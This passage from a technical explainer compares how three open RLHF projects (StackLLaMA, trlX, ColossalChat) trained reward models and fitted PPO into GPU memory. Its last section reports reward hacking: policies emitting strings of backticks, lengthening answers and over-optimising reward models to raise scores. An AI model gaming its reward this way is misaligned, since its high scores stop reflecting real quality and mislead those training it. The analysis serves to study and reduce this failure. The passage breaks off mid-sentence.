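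These comparisons have an advantage over Stack Exchange votes because people compared two replies directly and language models wrote the replies. During PPO, a reward model has to score machine-written text, and Rosset and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on votes could give low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked.

CarperAI and its collaborators trained reward models with between 160 million and 20 billion parameters. They started each from a supervised fine-tuned model, replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on the data once. The best was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which scored the preferred reply higher in 72% of test pairs. Their paper doesn't explain why the 20-billion-parameter model did worse. GPT-J was also the best for summarisation, where the team had 92,534 training comparisons.

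Reward model accuracy rose steadily, by about 1.8 percentage points for every 10,000 additional comparisons. Starting from the supervised model instead of the raw one added up to 2 points, about as much as 11,000 extra comparisons, and required no extra training because the supervised model already existed. At the same rate, going from 72% to 80% would take about 44,000 more comparisons. It would probably take many more in practice, if it were possible at all, because labelers disagree with each other too often, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

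### Replacing human judgements with synthetic ones

The trlX team also tested whether language models could supply the comparisons. They first asked models which of two replies was more helpful and checked the choices against the human labels in the HH test data. With one worked example in the prompt, text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's best commercial models, agreed with people 64% of the time, text-davinci-002 63% and GPT-NeoX-20B 57%. The GPT-J reward model, which was smaller than text-davinci-003 but trained on human comparisons, got 71% on the same test. The team thought 64% might still be enough for RLHF with synthetic data.

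The second idea was to assume that larger models write better replies, so the team could label pairs without a judge. They used text-davinci-003 to generate more than 150,000 user requests and kept about 60,000 after filtering out implausible and repetitive ones. Extending these to two turns produced about 120,000 samples. They then fine-tuned models with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters on 20,000 of the samples and collected replies from these models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In every pair, they labelled the stronger model's reply as the better one.

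The best reward model trained on these labels had 6.9 billion parameters and picked the "better" reply in more than 90% of held-out synthetic pairs. It scored only 61% on the human comparisons in the HH data, no better than text-davinci-002 with no examples in its prompt. The GPT-J model trained on human comparisons scored 78% on the synthetic pairs.

The likely reason is that a model can often identify which system wrote a reply without assessing its helpfulness. When asked for the steps for learning the guitar, the 125-million-parameter model produced "Practicing is key, when you can make more on your practice day". This is clearly worse than a coherent paragraph, but the human labellers had mostly been choosing between two fluent replies. The 90% therefore came from an easier task, and the team would have badly overestimated this reward model without the test on human data.

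The researchers also had text-davinci-003 choose between its own replies and those of text-davinci-002, presented in random order. It chose its own 58% of the time, which they took as a sign of impartiality. That conclusion is too strong, because only human judgements of the same pairs could show how often the newer model's replies were better. The appendix describing these experiments evaluates the labels and the reward models, but no chat model trained on them.

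### Why simple labels beat learned rewards for ILQL

ILQL, trlX's offline method, needs a reward for every answer in its data. Labelling preferred answers +1 and rejected ones −1 worked better than using GPT-J's scores, both on the HH data and in summarisation.

The team found the HH result surprising because a learned score, unlike a ±1 label, can separate a slightly better answer from a far better one. Their explanation is that the reward model sometimes scores a rejected answer above the preferred one, and ILQL then learns the reverse of what the person chose. The ±1 labels avoid this error because they always match the person's choice. At 72% accuracy, the reward model would make it in 28 of every 100 pairs it hadn't seen, though probably in fewer of the pairs it was trained on.

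PPO can't avoid reward-model errors by using human labels directly, because nobody has judged the policy's new answers. ILQL trains on answers that already have human labels, and a reward model trained on the same labels can add little beyond smoothing out inconsistent judgements. In this case, the reward model's errors apparently outweighed that benefit.

Differences between prompts may also have played a part. The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so all the scores for one prompt could be 3 points higher than those for another without changing the loss. ILQL would then train on rewards that vary for reasons unrelated to quality, whereas ±1 labels mean the same thing for every prompt. The paper doesn't test either explanation, but ±1 labels have the practical advantage of not requiring a trained reward model.

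### ColossalChat's reward model

HPC-AI Tech disclosed less about its reward model than the other two projects did. The bilingual dataset it released with ColossalChat contained instruction data for supervised fine-tuning but no comparisons. Colossal-AI's README describes the reward model's training data as manually ranked outputs for the same prompt but does not identify who ranked them.

ColossalChat's code can load two public datasets of comparisons, Anthropic's HH data and rm-static, whose name matches the static subset that CarperAI used. The README's example command saves the trained reward model as "rmstatic.pt", so HPC-AI Tech probably relied on rankings by Anthropic's crowdworkers, as CarperAI did. If so, the reward model learned only from English conversations, although ColossalChat was meant to answer in Chinese as well.

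The example command trains LLaMA-7B on four graphics processors with a loss called "log_exp". The name suggests

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

which is the standard loss written another way, since $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. On this point ColossalChat and StackLLaMA were the same.

The code joins each prompt to one of its replies, adds an end-of-text marker and cuts off text beyond a maximum length. Adding the marker is sensible. Askell and colleagues found that one improved their preference models, probably because a model without it cannot tell whether more text is coming. Cutting off long texts is riskier. If the prompt alone fills the available length and the code cuts from the end, both replies are lost and the reward model receives two identical texts, from which it can learn nothing.

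The README reports no accuracy for the reward model. HPC-AI Tech gave users a command for training one but no figure to check their result against before starting PPO.

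## The PPO loop and how it was fitted into memory

After training a reward model, each project could start PPO, the most compute-intensive of the three stages. The three codebases run much the same loop but fit its four networks onto the available graphics processors (GPUs) in different ways.

### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts. For StackLLaMA, Hugging Face put "Question:" before each prompt and "Answer:" after it, the same template it had used for SFT and the reward model. The policy generates an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores each answer.

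The code also stores the probability of each token in the answer, both under the policy that wrote it and under the reference model. These probabilities stay the same until the next rollout, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* explains, so the code only has to recompute the probabilities under the policy's current weights at every update.

The next steps use a small example, the prompt "usually" with the three-token answer ", he would", from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs OpenAI's 2019 code. Suppose the reward model scores this answer 0.4 and the KL coefficient β is 0.15, its starting value in OpenAI's code. The log-probabilities in the table also come from Hugging Face's post, but the value function's predictions are invented.

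| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.321 | −4.998 | −3.869 |
| Log-probability, policy | −3.653 | −5.041 | −3.234 |
| Difference | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 |
| Reward for this token | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| Predicted reward before this token | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| One-step surprise, δ | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Advantage | 0.158 | 0.061 | 0.005 |

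Each token's reward is −β times the policy's log-probability for that token minus the reference model's, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. (Hugging Face's post adds the KL terms, but they should be subtracted because they are a penalty.) The policy gave "would" about 1.9 times the probability that the reference model did, which lowers its reward by 0.095. It gave the comma a lower probability than the reference model did, which raises the comma's reward slightly.

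The advantage adds up the surprises from a token onward, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The table uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the values in the appendix of *trlX*. For "he", the sum is 0.056 + 0.95 × 0.005, or 0.061.

The choice of λ matters for long answers. With λ at 0.95, a surprise in the final score counts towards a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The opening of a long answer therefore gets almost no direct credit from the reward model, and its training signal depends on the value function having learned to recognise early whether an answer is going well.

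OpenAI's code then normalises the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and trlX does something similar. If the three tokens above were the whole batch, their advantages would become 1.32, −0.21 and −1.10. PPO would make the comma more likely and the other two tokens less likely, although all three advantages were positive before normalisation. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, but PPO still reinforces a token only if its advantage is above the batch average.

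The last step updates the weights. In Hugging Face's illustration, the code splits a batch of eight answers into two minibatches of four, and each minibatch into two micro-batches of two. It processes one micro-batch at a time to save memory and updates the weights after each minibatch, so four passes over the batch give eight updates. At the first update, the current policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every probability ratio is 1 and PPO's clipping can only take effect in later updates. The value function is trained at the same time to reduce the squared error of its predictions, and OpenAI's code also clips changes in those predictions.

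Writing the answers takes most of the time, because the policy has to run once for every new token. According to *trlX*, this step, called the rollout, can take up to ten times as long as a forward and backward pass combined. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) re-created the StackLLaMA experiment at Microsoft and measured 18.75 seconds per answer for PPO with LoRA, of which weight updates took only 1.52 seconds. The trlX library therefore lets users set a larger batch for rollouts than for updates, and ColossalChat's code also has separate settings for the two.

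### Where the codebases differ

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and the projects handled this differently. Hugging Face's code subtracts a fixed baseline from every score. According to Weights & Biases, CarperAI's early summariser subtracted the score of a human-written summary of the same Reddit post. This removes differences between prompts, which the reward model's training leaves arbitrary, but requires a human answer for every prompt. For its later models, the trlX team divided the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation and subtracted nothing.

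The projects also implement the value function differently. In Hugging Face's library, it is an extra output on the policy that gives one number per token, as *TRL* describes. In the trlX library, the policy and the value function can share the lower layers of the network. HPC-AI Tech's sample code creates a separate network. This is why *trlX* counts three models in memory during PPO (the policy, the reference model and the reward model), while other descriptions count four.

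ColossalChat's PPO stage has one more ingredient. Colossal-AI's README requires two datasets for it, a set of prompts and a "pretrain dataset", and the project's plan includes PPO-ptx, OpenAI's variant that mixes ordinary next-token training into PPO. The combined loss has the form

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + c \cdot L_{\text{next token}}$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the added term. The extra dataset is almost certainly there for this purpose. However, the README's sample entry isn't the kind of general text that OpenAI used. It is an instruction with a finished answer, a list of popular mobile games, and the README uses the same entry to illustrate the SFT data. Training on such examples would mostly keep the policy close to its supervised behaviour, and would do less to preserve what it had learned in pretraining.

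Hugging Face's published loop for StackLLaMA has no such term. The trlX team mentions mixing in pretraining data as a way to limit drops in benchmark scores, but doesn't list it among the settings for its own models.

### Why four networks need 168 GB

Hugging Face's memory estimate starts with the weights, which take 2 bytes each in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Training with Adam, the standard optimiser, adds 8 bytes per weight for two running averages of the gradients. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 70 GB to train, which barely fits on the 80 GB version of Nvidia's A100 card, the largest. A frozen model of the same size needs only 14 GB, for its weights.

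| Network | Trained during PPO | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 10 | 70 GB |
| Value function | Yes | 10 | 70 GB |
| Reference model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 168 GB |

This estimate is low because it leaves out gradients and activations. Gradients add another 14 GB for each trained network at 2 bytes per weight. Activations are the intermediate results that the code keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients.

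Activations can take about as much memory as everything else combined. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO on LLaMA-7B would need about 220 GB per GPU, including 101 GB for activations, even with one 800-token sequence at a time. They couldn't run this on their own machine, so they scaled the figure up from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their 112 GB for the models isn't directly comparable with the 168 GB above because they split Adam's optimizer state across eight GPUs.

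A project can reduce the total by training fewer weights, sharing weights between networks, storing each weight in fewer bytes, or spreading the numbers over more hardware. StackLLaMA combined the first three.

### StackLLaMA's shared 8-bit base

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{k} BA\right) h_{\text{in}}$$

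Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's input and output, $k$ is the rank and α is a scaling factor. A typical attention matrix in LLaMA-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, which Hugging Face used for StackLLaMA's supervised fine-tuning, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072. The 8.4 million trained parameters in the PPO adapter equal 64 such pairs, which would cover two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Adam's running averages for these parameters take less than 0.1 GB, compared with 56 GB if the whole model were trained.

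LoRA removes most of the extra memory that training needs, but the frozen weights still have to be stored. In Santacroce and colleagues' tests, PPO with LoRA took 68 GB per GPU. The models took up 53 GB of that, about what four 7-billion-parameter networks need at 2 bytes per weight. Hugging Face reduced memory use further by loading the frozen weights in an 8-bit format, which halves a 7-billion-parameter model to 7 GB, and by using a single copy for both the policy and the reference model.

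The policy and the reference model can share one network because they differ only in the adapter, which is switched off to get the reference model's outputs. Hugging Face therefore had to merge the SFT adapter into the base model before PPO. Otherwise, switching off the adapters would have left the original LLaMA as the reference, and the KL penalty would have pulled the policy back towards a model that had not been trained to answer questions.

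The value function adds only an output layer to this shared network. The reward model remains separate and needs 7 GB in 8-bit form or 14 GB in 16-bit form. The stored weights therefore total roughly 14 to 21 GB, compared with 168 GB for the full arrangement, though activations need additional memory. Hugging Face's rule of thumb for fine-tuning one model this way is 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, which suggests that models of 50 to 60 billion parameters could fit on an 80 GB card.

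Hugging Face sped up training with data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a complete copy of the setup and works on different prompts. This doesn't reduce the memory needed on each card, so the whole setup still has to fit on one.

Sharing weights between the policy and the value function may also make the trained model worse. Santacroce and colleagues at Microsoft compared PPO using separate LoRA adapters for the two with PPO using a single shared adapter. On Stack Exchange data, with GPT-4 as the judge, the version with separate adapters had an expected win rate of 55% against the team's other models, while the shared version had 40%. The team suspected that sharing made PPO less stable. StackLLaMA's design resembles the shared version, but the Microsoft models also combined the policy and reward model in one network, so the result might not apply to StackLLaMA.

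The version with separate adapters, which the team named Hydra-PPO, needs only one full base model for all four roles. That model and its adapters take about 16 GB. The team used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one, which made rollouts more efficient and cut the time per answer from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

### LLaMA-7B on two GPUs instead of eight

Hugging Face didn't report whether PPO with LoRA produces a worse model than PPO on all the weights. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer came closest to testing this in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). They reused the SFT and reward models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework that already had a published LLaMA-7B model trained with full PPO. AlpacaFarm's full PPO setup needs eight 80 GB A100s, in a server that cost about $200,000, while Sun and colleagues ran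 PPO with LoRA on two cards.

The team put the policy and value function on one GPU and the reference and reward models on the other. The second GPU was mostly idle, and the team could have avoided storing a separate reference model by switching off the policy's adapter, as Hugging Face did. Training therefore probably did not require two GPUs.

The adapters had rank 8 and contained 16.7 million weights, about 0.2% of LLaMA-7B's total. Sun and colleagues set the scaling parameter α to 64, and the default of 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 percentage points. Someone who tried only the default could easily have concluded that LoRA didn't work for PPO.

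After 100 steps, or about ten hours, the LoRA model's answers beat text-davinci-003's in 47.5% of comparisons. The full PPO model won 46.7%, and the SFT model that both started from won 37.0%. A panel of language models judged the answers to 805 instructions, which gives each win rate a sampling error of almost 2 points. LoRA and full PPO were therefore effectively tied.

The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the full PPO model had trained for the equivalent of only 40 steps in the LoRA setup, though its developers had chosen that stopping point based on its performance. The result is still good evidence that LoRA is adequate for short PPO runs on simple instructions, but much weaker evidence for longer runs or harder tasks, which the team didn't try.

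Removing the KL penalty didn't hurt the LoRA model, which then won 48.2% of comparisons. If that holds more generally, users of LoRA could do without the reference model and the memory it takes. However, the policy moved further from its starting point, and by step 180 its KL divergence was six times as large as with the standard penalty. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself restrains the policy by leaving most weights unchanged. To check this, they would have had to run full PPO without a penalty, but they didn't have the eight GPUs it required.

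LoRA also seemed to preserve factual accuracy. The team had the models write short biographies of 183 people and checked what share of the individual claims were correct. The SFT model scored 39.7%, the LoRA model 39.4% and the full PPO model 34.5%. The full PPO model also wrote the longest biographies, with nearly twice as many claims as the SFT model's, so its lower accuracy may come partly from making more claims.

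### Shared frozen layers in trlX

The trlX library supports LoRA too, but it has its own way to save memory, which CarperAI calls Hydra. (Microsoft's Hydra-PPO is a different method that also shares weights.) Hydra freezes the model's lower layers and shares them between the policy and the reference model. The two split only near the top, where the policy's branch is trained and the reference model's branch keeps its original weights. The code runs each text through the lower layers once and then through both branches.

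For a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy normally takes 70 GB and the reference model 14 GB, for a total of 84 GB. If half the layers are frozen, the shared lower half takes 7 GB, the trained upper half 35 GB and the frozen copy of the upper half 7 GB. The total is then 49 GB, a saving of about 42%. This rough estimate assumes that the parameters are spread evenly over the layers, but it agrees well with *trlX*, which reports savings of nearly 50% for larger models.

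The team tested how many layers it could freeze in models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, training each for 6,000 steps to write text with positive sentiment. Freezing about half the layers didn't lower the maximum reward. Freezing all but two did, and the drop was greater for larger models. The team guesses that most of the task-specific computation in larger models happens in the middle layers.

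LoRA did even better on the same task. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, it trained only 0.03% of the weights, about 2 million, and cut memory use to a third. Adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, reached the maximum reward. But writing positive text is so easy that this is weak evidence of how small an adapter can be for a general assistant. The same applies to the half-frozen result, although the team also reports that freezing layers stabilised training on harder tasks and sometimes made the KL penalty unnecessary.

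LoRA also shortened training with ILQL, trlX's offline method. The table shows how long each model took to reach its best reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

| Model | Training | Best reward | Time | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | All weights | −1.77 | 286 minutes | 16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | LoRA | −1.68 | 58 minutes | 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | All weights | −1.88 | 156 minutes | 32 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | LoRA on the last 8 layers | −1.89 | 28 minutes | 16 |

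With LoRA, training the larger model took 7.5 GPU-hours, down from about 83, and reached almost the same reward. Some of the saving may be due to the learning rate, which the team also changed for these runs. PPO would probably gain less from LoRA because it spends so much of its time generating answers.

For larger models, trlX can also split the work across machines. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices between GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. The team recommends these methods for models above 20 billion parameters and used them to train models of up to 70 billion.

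This didn't make trlX faster than its main rival, Microsoft's RLHF library DeepSpeed-Chat, released in April 2023. The figures below are answers processed per second per GPU during PPO training of Meta's older OPT models.

| Size of OPT model | trlX | DeepSpeed-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 30 billion | 0.12 | 0.14, with LoRA |
| 66 billion | 0.043, with half the parameters trained | 0.076, with LoRA |

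*trlX* describes the library as competitive with DeepSpeed-Chat, which is fair for the two smaller models, where trlX was 5% to 7% slower. The results for the larger models aren't directly comparable, because DeepSpeed-Chat trained only LoRA adapters while trlX trained many more weights, and because the trlX team calculated DeepSpeed-Chat's speeds from published training times instead of measuring them.

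### Sharding and offloading in ColossalChat

HPC-AI Tech kept the four networks separate and relied mainly on Colossal-AI, its software for training large models. Its methods include sharding, which divides numbers among the GPUs instead of storing a full copy on each. The ZeRO-2 version shards the gradients and Adam's running averages. ZeRO-3 also shards the weights, so each GPU fetches the missing pieces from the others when it needs them. In the ideal case, ZeRO-3 would reduce the 168 GB to 21 GB on each of eight GPUs.

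ZeRO-2 saves less memory because every GPU still holds all the weights. Four 7-billion-parameter networks in 16-bit form take up 56 GB per GPU, which would not fit on a 40 GB card without further savings such as LoRA or smaller reward and value networks.

The other main method is offloading, which keeps some of the numbers in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU when needed. Ordinary memory is much cheaper, but the transfers take time. Colossal-AI's README gives commands for training LLaMA-7B on modest hardware:

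- on one 24 GB GPU with LoRA at rank 16, which used 19.1 GB;
- on one 24 GB GPU without LoRA, if the computer has enough ordinary memory for offloading;
- on four 32 GB GPUs without LoRA, with ZeRO-2 and offloading.

All three commands are for supervised fine-tuning, which involves only one network, so they don't show that PPO would fit on the same hardware.

HPC-AI Tech's *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI* advertises a replication of ChatGPT's training process with 1.6 GB of GPU memory. The article later gives the exact figure as 1.62 GB, for a model with 120 million parameters. The smallest LLaMA is nearly 60 times as large. One of the published benchmark commands trains a GPT-2 model of about this size with a batch size of one and offloading to ordinary memory, which is probably how the company obtained the figure. This shows that the code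 runs on a cheap GPU, but a chatbot this small would be of little use.

The company's other headline claim is that Colossal-AI trained 7.73 times faster than PyTorch on a single server with several GPUs. PyTorch's ordinary data parallelism stores a full copy of everything on each GPU. HPC-AI Tech reports that, even on an 80 GB card, this method could run the process only for models of up to about 780 million parameters, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with trlX or Hugging Face's LoRA setup would have been more useful to someone choosing among the three.

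A claim from the same test that is more relevant to LLaMA is that Colossal-AI could run PPO on one 80 GB card for models of up to 8 billion parameters, about ten times PyTorch's limit. This is plausible, since offloading can move most of the 168 GB off the card. All of these figures are a vendor's measurements of its own product, and they cover memory and speed, not the quality of the resulting models.

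The README also includes a comparison with DeepSpeed-Chat. HPC-AI Tech ran only its own code and took the DeepSpeed-Chat numbers from a Microsoft blog post. But it published the exact command and machine type, eight 40 GB A100s rented from Amazon, so others could check its half of the comparison.

### Hyperparameters and what the trlX team learned about them

PPO is sensitive to its settings. The trlX paper gives the most detailed advice on them, but its main text and appendix report different settings for its own runs. The table compares the two and adds the settings from the two later studies of LLaMA-7B.

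| Setting | trlX, main text | trlX, appendix | Sun and colleagues | Santacroce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 | 256 for rollouts, 128 for updates | 1 or 4 per GPU in the speed tests |
| Weights trained | 8 layers | All but 8 layers | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.000008, by model size | 0.000005 | – | – |
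| Passes over each batch | 4 (summarisation) | 4 | – | – |
| γ and λ | – | 1 and 0.95 | – | 1 and 0.95 |

The main text and the appendix differ by a factor of two on both the KL coefficient and the batch size. The text describes eight layers as unfrozen, while the appendix lists eight as frozen. For a 32-layer model, the first means training a quarter of the layers and the second three quarters. The appendix row may be mislabelled. The text also describes the KL penalty as constant, but the appendix lists a target KL of 6, which normally matters only if the code adjusts β during training.

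OpenAI's 2019 code adjusted β this way, also with a target of 6, but slowly. Under the formula Hugging Face documents, a batch of 256 answers could change β by at most about 0.5%. Anyone reproducing the trlX models should check the published configuration files and training logs before relying on either version of the settings.

The team's firmest advice is to use at least 128 answers per batch. PPO learns from a noisy signal, because each answer is a random sample and its score comes from an imperfect reward model. A larger batch averages out more of this noise and makes results vary less between runs. It also requires fewer updates for the same number of prompts, so the policy has less opportunity to overfit the reward model. The team also stopped training early to limit this overfitting.

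The advice to scale rewards follows from how the KL penalty works. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the same β restrains the policy half as much. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation puts them on a common scale, so a value of β that works with one reward model is more likely to work with another. How much this helps is less clear, because the main text of *trlX* says the scaling "significantly improves performance", while the appendix says it gives "a small boost".

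Scaling also makes β harder to compare between projects. StableVicuna started at 0.1, 20 times the value in trlX's main text, but its penalty wasn't necessarily 20 times as strong. Santacroce and colleagues normalised their reward models' scores to between −1 and 1, so their 0.02 isn't on the same scale as trlX's values either. The right strength also depends on the task. The trlX team could relax the penalty for its assistants but found it important for summarisation.

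The team recommends a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of what it used to fine-tune its assistants. It doesn't explain why, but smaller steps make sense when the gradients are noisy and a bad update also affects the answers the policy learns from next. The advice applies to training the original weights directly. LoRA usually needs larger steps, and the team's own LoRA runs with ILQL used 0.0002, 40 times as high.

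## How the policies exploited their reward models

A PPO run can go wrong even as its reward curve looks good, because the policy learns to produce whatever raises the reward model's score, including text that scores well only because of the reward model's errors. Hugging Face encountered this problem while training StackLLaMA, and CarperAI saw it in its trlX models. Neither group studied it systematically, but other researchers soon did, including one team that used StackLLaMA's data and training library.

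### StackLLaMA's repeated code marks

In some of Hugging Face's training runs, including one plotted in its StackLLaMA post, the reward suddenly shot up. When the team looked at the policy's output, it found mostly a string of three backticks repeated over and over.

In the training answers, three backticks open or close a block of code. According to the team, the reward model had learned to favour code blocks because answers containing them usually rank higher. The policy could then get a high score by writing the backticks without any code.

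This explanation is plausible because Stack Exchange users wrote both answers in every training pair, and they rarely post a page of backticks. The reward model therefore had almost no examples from which to learn that backticks are worthless on their own. Hugging Face reports that the model ordered 67% of held-out pairs correctly, but people wrote those answers too, so the figure doesn't show how it would score a string of backticks.

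The incentive depends on how strongly votes favour code. Suppose answers with code beat otherwise similar answers in 70% of pairs. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it scores the answer with code higher by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. If the reward model ties that bonus to the code-block mark rather than the code inside the block, the policy can get the bonus by writing a single mark, and may get more by adding others.

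Hugging Face said it saw the problem "fairly rarely" and that the KL penalty should generally counteract it. The run behind the released model took 20 hours on 24 A100s, and its reward curve was less suspicious, levelling off after about 1,000 steps. A plateau doesn't rule out milder exploitation, because reward can also level off once the policy has gained most of what it can by exploiting the reward model.

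### Why the KL penalty may not stop repetition

The penalty for each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and these penalties are summed over the answer. If the policy is almost certain to write another mark, its own probability is close to 1, so the penalty depends only on the probability the reference model assigns to the mark. That probability is very low for the first mark in an odd place, so the penalty is large. But language models tend to continue a repetition once it has started, so after a few marks the reference model also assigns a high probability to another one, and each further mark adds very little to the total penalty.

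As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives each of the first three marks a probability of 0.7%, for a negative log probability of about 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). It gives each of the next 100 marks a probability of 98%, or 0.02 nats. The total is 3 × 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 17 nats, which makes the penalty 3.4 at β = 0.2. If the reward model scores this string 5 points above a normal answer, the policy still gains 1.6 points after the penalty.

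An ordinary answer can receive a larger penalty. If the policy writes 103 sensible tokens and drifts from the reference model by an average of 0.2 nats on each, the total is 20.6 nats and the penalty is 4.1. The penalty measures how improbable the answer is under the reference model, and a long run of backticks can be more probable than a long answer in a slightly different style.

Raising β to 0.3 would increase the KL penalty for the backticks to 5.1 and remove the net gain in reward, but it would also hold back useful changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the same trade-off: a token-level KL penalty can reduce exploitation considerably but also restricts what the policy can learn. Lambert, who worked on StackLLaMA, says a stronger penalty may also mean more training steps to move the policy the same distance.

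In *A Long Way to Go*, however, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) guess that repetitive, broken outputs would have a higher KL divergence from the initial policy, so the KL penalty should steer training away from them. They didn't measure this, but one of their experiments, described below, offers some support for it.

Both views may be right, at different points in a run. In the example, 17 nats means that the reference model would write exactly this string about once in 24 million answers. PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so it would almost never produce the full string by chance. It would have to build up to it in stages, perhaps from an answer with one misplaced mark. Writing that first mark every time incurs a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, more than the 0.85 reward it received in the earlier illustration. The penalty can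 therefore keep most runs from adding the first marks, which fits Hugging Face's impression that the problem was rare, but it does little to stop a run that has got past them.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that exploitation spreads quickly once it begins. In all but one of its training runs with deliberately biased judges, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the onset. The exception required a tightly structured format, which may have been hard for the small model to produce, according to the paper. Backticks, by contrast, are very easy to produce. However, the judges in these runs scored answers against rubrics, so the results are only loosely comparable to those from a reward model trained on votes.

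### Overfitting in trlX

In *trlX*, CarperAI and its collaborators report that their general assistants overfitted heavily to the reward model when training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak.

Lambert would call this over-optimisation. An over-optimised policy can earn high rewards even on new prompts, whereas an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. The policy's answers are no better despite the high rewards, because the reward model measures the wrong thing. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model therefore won't expose the problem.

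The team responded with early stopping, large batches and frozen layers, which all limit how far the policy moves. None of them corrects the reward model, so they also prevent any real improvement that would have come later.

Early stopping is difficult in practice because a team can't use the reward to decide when to stop. *trlX* doesn't explain how the team chose when to stop, and it reports a constant 9,000 training steps for its assistants. Anthropic had a method that needs no new human judgements. As Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model for PPO and the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

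Even this check can miss exploits, because two reward models trained on halves of the same dataset will share any bias found throughout it. On Stack Exchange data, both would probably have learned to favour code blocks, and both might have rewarded the backticks.

The trlX team also observed that ILQL, its offline method, was much more robust to overfitting than PPO, though the paper reports this as a qualitative observation without measurements. The difference is unsurprising because ILQL learned directly from human labels. Its runs had no reward model to exploit, and the policy never received a score for text it generated. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of the whole offline setup, but not whether ILQL's learning rule would resist a flawed reward model better than PPO's.

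Observations like these are enough to show that exploitation happened, since Hugging Face saw the reward rise in the same run that produced useless text. But Hugging Face didn't report how many runs were affected or test its explanation, for example by scoring the same answers with and without extra backticks. The trlX paper likewise reports no controlled comparison of runs that differ only in length, penalty or batch size, so it's unclear which remedy helped most.

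### How much of the reward came from longer answers

Singhal and colleagues made such comparisons for answer length, which is much easier to overlook than backticks. One of their three settings closely follows StackLLaMA. They trained LLaMA-7B with LoRA in Hugging Face's TRL library, starting from Hugging Face's supervised model and using 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs. The other two used WebGPT's human comparisons and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model deliberately wrote better and worse replies.

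PPO made answers longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the higher reward came from this, the team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the models only within each bucket:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b w_b \left(\bar{r}_{\text{PPO},b} - \bar{r}_{\text{SFT},b}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in bucket $b$ and $w_b$ is the bucket's share of all answers from both models. Suppose short answers earn 1 and long answers 2, whichever model writes them. If the SFT model writes 80% short answers and the PPO model 20%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the non-length gain is zero.

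| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

On WebGPT, PPO increased reward almost entirely by making answers longer. It seems to have relied less on length on Stack Exchange, but Singhal and colleagues point out that the supervised model's answers there were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain little by lengthening them. Technical questions may also give a reward model more signals to use besides length.

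The bucket method worked less well on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, where the two models' answers overlapped so little in length that few buckets contained enough answers from both for a good comparison. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The main result held up, with length still explaining 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack Exchange and 81% on RLCD.

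Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, and some of the added text may have been useful. The team tested this by replacing the learned reward with one that ignored content altogether:

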